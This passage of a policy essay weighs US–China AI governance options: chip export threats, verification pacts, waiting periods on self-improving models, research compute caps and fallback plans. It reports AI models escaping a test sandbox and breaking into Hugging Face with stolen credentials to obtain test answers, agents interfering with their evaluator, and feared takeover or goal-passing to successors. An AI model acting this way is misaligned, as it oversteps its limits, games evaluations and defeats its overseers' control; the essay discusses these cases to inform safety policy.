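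But the threat has to be conditional. If Beijing expects Washington to restrict its chips whether or not it signs, the restrictions give it no reason to sign. This is the main problem with using current American policy as that threat. The public accounts of the November rule don't mention anything China could do to get it lifted, and Bessent defends the controls as a way to stay ahead. Beijing probably sees them as a plan to keep China permanently in second place.

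Washington could still offer to relax existing controls. But a president who did would face the same critics who objected to the H200 sales, and they would have a stronger case, because chips shipped to China would stay there if the deal collapsed. If Congress wrote the controls into law, the president might not be able to make the offer. The policy of keeping a fixed lead wouldn't help much either, because its purpose is to keep China behind.

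The threat would also work slowly. China would keep the chips it already has, so a smaller supply of new ones would hurt more each year as the old ones went out of date. If recursive self-improvement is only a year or two away, the pressure might come too late to influence the decision that matters. If it is ten years away, China's own chip factories could make the threat much weaker by then.

China can make threats too. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, points out that China leads the United States in producing rare earths, most metals, batteries, transformers and electricity. American data centers need several of these. The National Interest argues that fear of trade disruption had already reshaped American chip policy by the end of 2025. If the two countries try to throttle each other, they could therefore end up in a trade war that slows both for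 a while but establishes no inspections.

### Does China need a deal?

Goldstein and Salib assume that pressure can make a deal more attractive to China than racing. The critic of Plan A doubts that China will see any need for a deal. The critic puts America's lead at perhaps eight months, and isn't sure that it will grow or that AI will advance fast enough for eight months to be decisive. Even if both were true, Beijing might not realize it in time. China is a confident, rising power, and the critic thinks it would be a big change for its leaders to decide within a few years that they need one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid their downfall.

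Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken Plan A's case for expecting China to sign. But he replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind generally does.

This is a good point, but it depends on one side admitting that it is falling behind, and each side has a reason to think that waiting helps it. Bessent says that China's chips are probably many years behind, while 周 says that the gap in frontier technology keeps narrowing. Both could be right, because they are talking about different things. If so, neither government would feel much pressure to settle.

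Beijing also has a historical reason to be careful. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning to a Chinese counterpart how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart answered. Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but someone who associates the two will be suspicious of an offer from the stronger side.

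There is some evidence in the other direction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects warnings from prominent Chinese figures. One of them, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. These warnings are weaker evidence than the Party journal's article, because MIRI wants a treaty and was looking for encouraging statements, and because a scientist can sign an open letter without committing the government. The article carries more weight because of where it appeared. Xi has now told Trump that AI must remain under human control, which at least gives Chinese officials permission to discuss the subject.

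China's leaders probably don't want a deal on superintelligence yet, but they could quickly change their minds after a serious accident, especially one involving a Chinese model. Fear of the technology would be a better basis for an agreement than pressure from Washington, because it would give them their own reason to comply.

### A pact without trust

Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would start with the accidents both countries fear. Washington and Beijing disagree about surveillance, censorship and the values AI should have, and probably won't settle these questions soon. But neither benefits from an AI that copies itself, evades oversight, speeds up the creation of its successors, or helps someone build a biological weapon.

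Wagman therefore advises the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI should move. These signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If they showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Nobody can check compliance perfectly, so the aim would be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

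The model supports this, since even mediocre inspections can be enough if cheating is expensive. The plan is also easier to sign than a speed limit, because a government that doubts the danger would lose little by promising to stop at a point it doesn't think AI will reach.

But some of the warning signs may already be present. Wagman mentions an incident in which AI agents acted beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, and Chinese companies want models that train themselves. Both countries would know during the negotiations that strict definitions of the signs might force them to brake soon after signing, but definitions loose enough to avoid that might give very little warning. Wagman also lists a sudden rise in compute, which is hard to define when companies' spending on compute has been growing severalfold a year.

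Somebody would also have to decide that a warning sign had appeared. The critic of Plan A makes a comparison with the Cold War that applies here too. Both superpowers had radar that could show a missile launch, and each knew that the other had it. There is no such signal for a dangerous advance in AI, so governments would have to rely on a panel of experts, who would probably disagree.

The throttling threat could supply the penalty for cheating that Wagman's pact needs, because losing access to chips would hurt China. It is harder to find an equal penalty for an American violation. China could cut off rare earths or other materials, but companies can often stockpile these or find other suppliers over time. If only China's violations carried a serious penalty, the agreement would again look to Beijing like an unequal treaty.

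### What influence do other countries have?

Other governments have the most influence over the threat to throttle China. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that China needs for advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Without their cooperation, an American threat would be weaker. They could ask for something in return, such as a seat in the negotiations or a promise that Washington will lift the controls once China complies.

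Taiwan is in a much weaker position than you would expect from its factories. Xi brought up Taiwan's status with Trump at the same meeting where they discussed AI, and Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States doesn't support "Taiwan independence". Taiwan's government has to worry that the two powers will bargain over the island without giving it a say.

Countries that host data centers have a smaller kind of leverage. Chinese developers rent American chips in Southeast Asia, so American officials need some cooperation from governments there to find out who is using them. Those governments could ask for chips of their own in return.

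Most other countries have neither chips nor the machines to make them. They can give an agreement legitimacy and choose whose AI to buy, but their votes at the UN won't stop a training run in the United States or China. China is appealing to them with open models, offers of computing power and an international organization, while the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

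Europe could eventually matter more. The EU's industrial AI envoy wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness (*Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, November 2026). That would be nearly twice China's share before the deal in Plan A's scenario. With that share, neither the United States nor China could safely leave Europe out of an agreement to limit compute.

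## Which decisions today depend on the end state chosen?

Governments and companies are already selling chips, approving data centers and publishing models without waiting for anyone to choose an end state, and some of what they do now will limit the choice later. A government that hasn't made up its mind should therefore pay close attention to which of its decisions it could reverse.

The table shows what supporters of each end state would want from five current decisions. Few of the plans discuss all five, so some entries follow from a plan's logic rather than its text.

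| | Sell advanced chips to rivals | Build data centers | Put checks in chips now | Release frontier weights | Slow the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting lead | No | Fast, at home or in allied countries | Yes, to catch smugglers | No | Only as far as the lead allows |
| Balance kept by threat | Some, if it can track them | Far from cities and open to attack | Yes, to prevent false alarms | Not dangerous ones | Yes, above all for automated research |
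| Agreed halt | Only to members | Stop | Yes, urgently | No | Stop |
| Slow development under inspection (Plan A) | Only under a deal | Many, declared and within a rival's reach | Yes, urgently | No | Yes, together, for about a decade |
| Single international body | Only to countries that comply | Shared or inspected sites | Yes | No | Yes, at the body's pace |
| No planned end state | Mostly yes | As customers need them | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Only on strong evidence |
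| **Can a government undo it?** | It can lift a ban but can't recall chips | It can close sites, at great cost | It can switch checks off but can't add them quickly | Not once people have copies | Mostly, if the slowdown is short |
| **Suits several end states** | Withholding, with terms for selling later | Declaring every large site | Developing them now | Holding back and deciding later | Verified disclosure and waiting periods |
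| **Closes some off** | Unconditional sales | Secret or heavily fortified sites | Waiting for a treaty first | Release | Full speed into automated research |

### Chips and data centers

If the US government blocks the sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company this year, it can still allow the sale next year, but it can't recall chips that are already running in Inner Mongolia. That is a good reason for an undecided government to withhold them. A lasting lead, a halt and Plan A are all easier to start while few countries have large numbers of chips, and Belfield's chip agreement depends on having chips to offer as a reward for accepting inspections. Keeping chips scarce matters much less to people who want no planned end state.

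Withholding chips also has some permanent effects. A Chinese developer that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia. Supporters of deterrence have another reason to be cautious about withholding them, because a rival with very few chips has little to lose if others retaliate against its data centers. They would care more about knowing where the chips are than about keeping China from having any.

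*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the three chip-control bills that Amodei's November essay backs: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Laws like these keep more options open if they include terms for lifting the controls. Without such terms, they suit a government that wants to lead forever, but they make it harder to offer China anything in a negotiation.

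Building data centers is harder to undo. A government can close one, but by then a power company, a town and thousands of customers may depend on it. Its location is also very hard to change, and that matters for some plans. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave data centers exposed so that rivals could disable them, and Plan A would put new ones in third countries. A country that builds all its data centers under mountains makes both plans much less workable. A halt needs no new data centers, and Davidson's dry-tinder objection is a reason to build fewer even under Plan A.

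A government that hasn't chosen an end state could still require owners to declare every large computing site and leave room there for monitoring equipment. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommended early steps against "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside a future agreement. These steps would help with almost any agreement and would cost little if nobody ever signed one.

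A broad ban on new data centers would suit the goal of halting AI development, but IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* treats such bans as a danger. It warns that a political backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, and sees this as a reason to prepare better ones now. That seems right, because a government with no other way to slow AI down may restrict whatever voters are angry about.

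### Checks inside chips

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), hardware can help inspectors if governments control where chips go or manufacturers change how chips work. Governments could start controlling where chips go fairly quickly, but new chip features would take at least five and a half years to develop and become widespread, by the estimate Ansari cites. If a government waits for a treaty before funding these features, it will probably have to enforce the treaty without them.

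The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough to enforce purely American rules. An American company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers, whereas a foreign government might. The most advanced checks are therefore worth developing mainly for an international deal. Simpler ones, such as location checks, would be useful even if the United States only wanted to stay ahead.

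Ball objects that such features amount to a legally required back door, and this objection applies under every end state. A government could promise to leave the checks switched off until a treaty takes effect, but owners would have to trust that promise, and hackers might find the feature before then. It makes sense to design and test the hardware now but postpone deciding whether to require it.

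### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest of the five decisions to reverse. By 2025 MIRI's researchers had concluded that it was no longer feasible to stop people from using the large open models already in circulation. A developer that keeps a model closed for a year can still publish it afterward, perhaps once software companies have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. But the delay has a downside, especially for people in poorer countries who can't afford the closed models.

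Most of the end states rely on keeping some capability away from someone, so they favor closed frontier weights. A country can't keep a lead in models that its rival can download. A halt or Plan A would be easier to break if a covert project could start from a published frontier model instead of training its own. Resilience is the exception, because its supporters would rather focus on defenses that work no matter who has the model.

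A government that wants a lead may also be tempted to publish models so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. It could publish models a generation behind the frontier. But an American ban on open weights wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, the best of which were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Without China's agreement, a ban would delay open access to frontier capabilities by months rather than years.

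### Who is asking for a slowdown?

The most debated decision is whether to slow frontier AI development. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

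The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want to be able to slow down at some point. Someone who favors a halt, a lead or Plan A could sign such a request without changing their position.

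The statement followed a serious security failure. During a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, two of the company's models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet through an unknown weakness, and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the test.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a group of agents as badly misaligned as the ones in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

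Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In Salib's summary, the proposed deal with China would ban some uses, such as designing biological weapons, require safety tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

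Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show what misaligned agents do. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei proposed that American legislation include at least five elements:

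1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

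He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they comply with it. That is nearly the opposite of Ball's scheme, in which legal protection is the main reward for accepting oversight.

Anthropic took two small steps of its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

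### How much time does a waiting period buy?

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

A made-up example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose that each new generation takes six months of work at today's speed, and that each one doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. The company keeps working with its older models during the wait. The generations would then be ready after this many months:

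| Generation | No wait | Two weeks | 75 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 13 | 16.5 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 12 | 14.5 | 19.5 |

A 75-day wait delays the second generation by only about five weeks, because research continues during the wait. By the fourth generation, the delay is more than three months. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is improving itself quickly, which is also when a slowdown is most useful. Someone who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly could easily accept the rule, because if they are right, it would change very little.

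The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its own, much more detailed forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

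Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining was estimated to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figures for the longer wait assume that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If the law covered only major new models, a company could release many small updates and use each one immediately. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps its rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but so far it has adopted the rule only as an experiment.

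Both sets of figures are also medians from wide distributions, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the longer wait is high. AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for when AI will fully automate even ordinary coding range from 2027 to 2030. A two-month shift is small compared with that range, so nobody could tell afterward whether the rule had worked. The group also favors a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which is a reason to check whether other models give similar results.

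Even so, Amodei wants an extra year or two, and by these estimates the waiting period he suggests would add only about two months before AI research is fully automated. The rest would have to come from his fifth principle, slowing progress in other ways, or an agency that made the wait much longer. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a wait three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's initial one.

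A waiting period has benefits besides delay. Companies could sell a new model before they could use it to build the next one, so outsiders might discover its problems before that work began. The waiting period would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals.

### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute would limit the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% for research that doesn't add to capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan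 A or a halt.

A cut from 64% to 15% would leave the company with less than a quarter of its research compute. In Tadepalli's model of research, that would slow software progress to about half its previous speed, or to under a quarter if AIs running on the same chips were doing the research.

However, the cap limits a share of a growing total. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year. A company whose compute grew that fast would be back to its pre-cap level of research compute in just over a year. Its research would still be slower than without the cap, but the cap would have to tighten every year to hold research compute at a fixed level. Decisions about data centers and pacing are therefore connected, because rapid construction weakens any limit written as a percentage.

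The company would also need another use for the compute it could no longer spend on capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggested using at least 70% of compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company secretly used that share to make its models more capable, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results for free.

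*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) challenges the idea that compute for safety should come from capability research. In its economic model, a regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without taking too much service from customers or delaying any capability too long. Moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

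That result suggests that companies could gain a lot of safety without slowing down, although a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be terrible. Gan's model also excludes the kind of long slowdown that Dean and Larsen want, because its regulator has to meet a deadline for every capability. And it assumes that more compute reliably produces more safety knowledge.

### Why the two sides disagree about caps

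Amodei would block a dangerous model until its developer had made it safe enough, while the AI Futures Project would rather start with a cap. Both rules would slow companies down, but at different times and for different reasons.

A compute cap slows safe and dangerous work alike, and most of the extra time it provides comes while models are still fairly weak. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the same hidden goals, a cap would let the company keep using that model with less compute, but a rule based on safety would require it to stop using the model until it had fixed the problem. A safety rule would also give companies a reason to use a design that is safer but much less efficient.

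The AI Futures Project accepted all this in August, and thought a limit on each company's risk would be the ideal rule if governments could apply it well. But it objects that nobody can measure the risk reliably yet. Companies would press the assessors for favorable judgments, and an official could use a vague standard to punish a company the government disliked. A cap gives auditors a number to check and applies equally to every frontier company.

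In the group's example, three companies are each allowed to run an average risk of permanent AI takeover of 1% per month. That is roughly 14,000 times the risk an aircraft would accumulate over a month at the hourly rate of catastrophic failure that American regulators accept. Yet it might be hard to prove that a company was even below 1%, because no one has seen an intelligence explosion and the assessors couldn't learn from a previous takeover.

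For the next year or so, the cap looks like the better rule, because companies could start recording their compute use immediately. The case for Amodei's rule will get stronger if testing improves. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) presents combining caps with waiting periods as the ideal. The cap would slow research at once, and the waiting period would have more effect later.

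All of these rules need an honest account of what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that even a waiting period would fail if a company could run the forbidden model on chips that auditors weren't monitoring. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies report every two weeks and describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those they say don't add to capabilities. Governments could use these disclosures to enforce a treaty, reassure a rival or learn how fast AI is advancing, so they are one of the safest measures for a government that hasn't chosen an end state.

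### Would a year or two be enough?

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland agrees that this is the goal but thinks reaching it would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them.

A delay of many years would almost certainly require an agreement with China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. In the group's illustrative numbers, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. Careful American regulation that still keeps the country ahead reduces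 that to about 40%, which is much lower but still a substantial risk.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about how long the United States could slow down safely. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, which will increasingly mean more AI researchers, more experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces, so it could regain speed quickly if it needed to. But Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. Someone who wants a lasting lead would therefore combine chip controls, which give the country time, with pacing, which uses some of that time for safety.

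People who haven't chosen an end state could still support a conditional slowdown. IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If companies crossed one, the government would, for example, encourage them to shift resources to new applications and wider use of existing AI. Research would slow only if a threshold was crossed, but officials would need to recognize quickly that this had happened.

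The two sides can act together before they agree on how hard alignment is, because their first steps are the same. Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and calls waiting periods promising. The disagreement becomes urgent after the first year, when someone has to decide whether to speed up again.

### Could companies start again?

A company can end a pause in a day, but it can't recover the time it lost to competitors. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, therefore proposes that one company stop its capability research and resume if others don't stop in response. The company would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, which would make the pause much easier to reverse. Irving admits that the company would still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding.

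Others fear that AI development would never recover. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that much of the recent progress comes from growing investment, which depends on momentum. If investors lost confidence, the money would disappear and might not come back for a very long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this worry strange, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

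Investors didn't seem frightened by the first small slowdown, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News. That is one day's trading, and six weeks is very different from six years, but it is some evidence against the claim that any delay would cause a collapse. Grace is probably right about a pause of a year or two. A halt of several decades could be harder to reverse, because researchers would retire and governments would have built institutions to prevent AI progress.

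A slowdown that officials can adjust avoids some of this problem. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable, and that a complete pause taken too early might leave less time for the critical period. Officials could adjust a cap or tax as they learn more, but companies would constantly press them to loosen it.

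Racing may be the least reversible choice. If a company reaches full recursive self-improvement and loses control, nobody can go back and take the extra year. A short, verified slowdown therefore makes sense under most of the end states, and also for people who are unsure which one they prefer.

### If China won't agree

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or a halt. The AI Futures Project's fallback, Plan B, applies only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race to superintelligence no matter what. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while using various strategies to slow China down.

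Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead that has to last four years. If China advances at its normal speed, the United States can slow down only to 83% of normal speed, which gains eight months for safety work. If the United States can cut China's speed in half, it can slow itself to 33% and gain 32 months. Three quarters of that time comes from slowing China. Plan B therefore has a lot in common with a lasting lead, even though its supporters would prefer a treaty.

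This also makes it awkward to prepare during the talks. Tighter chip controls, better defenses against theft and plans to disrupt Chinese projects would look to Beijing like preparations to win. China might reasonably ask whether Washington would continue them after signing. Officials in Washington might also bargain less seriously if they thought they had a good alternative.

American preparations can make a deal with Beijing more or less likely. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to Beijing if Washington keeps it, and 1 if Washington signs and then carries out Plan B anyway. If racing is worth 3, Beijing should sign only if it thinks the chance that Washington will keep its word is above two thirds. If American preparations reduce the value of racing to 2, that chance only has to be above one third. But if they also reduce Beijing's confidence from 70% to 30%, Beijing should reject a deal it would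 have narrowly accepted without them.

Having no fallback would also be risky, because China would be catching up while the United States was paused and could gain by prolonging the talks. A conditional threat to throttle China's AI development, mainly by restricting its chip supply, could make stalling less attractive.

The United States could reduce the damage by starting with preparations that would also be useful under a deal, such as better protection for model weights, embedded auditors and verified reports on compute. It could put off any plans for sabotage until the talks had failed, and say publicly which controls it would lift once inspections were working. It could also set a date for ending its own pause. Beijing would then have less to gain by stalling, but it would also know exactly when the Americans would start racing again.
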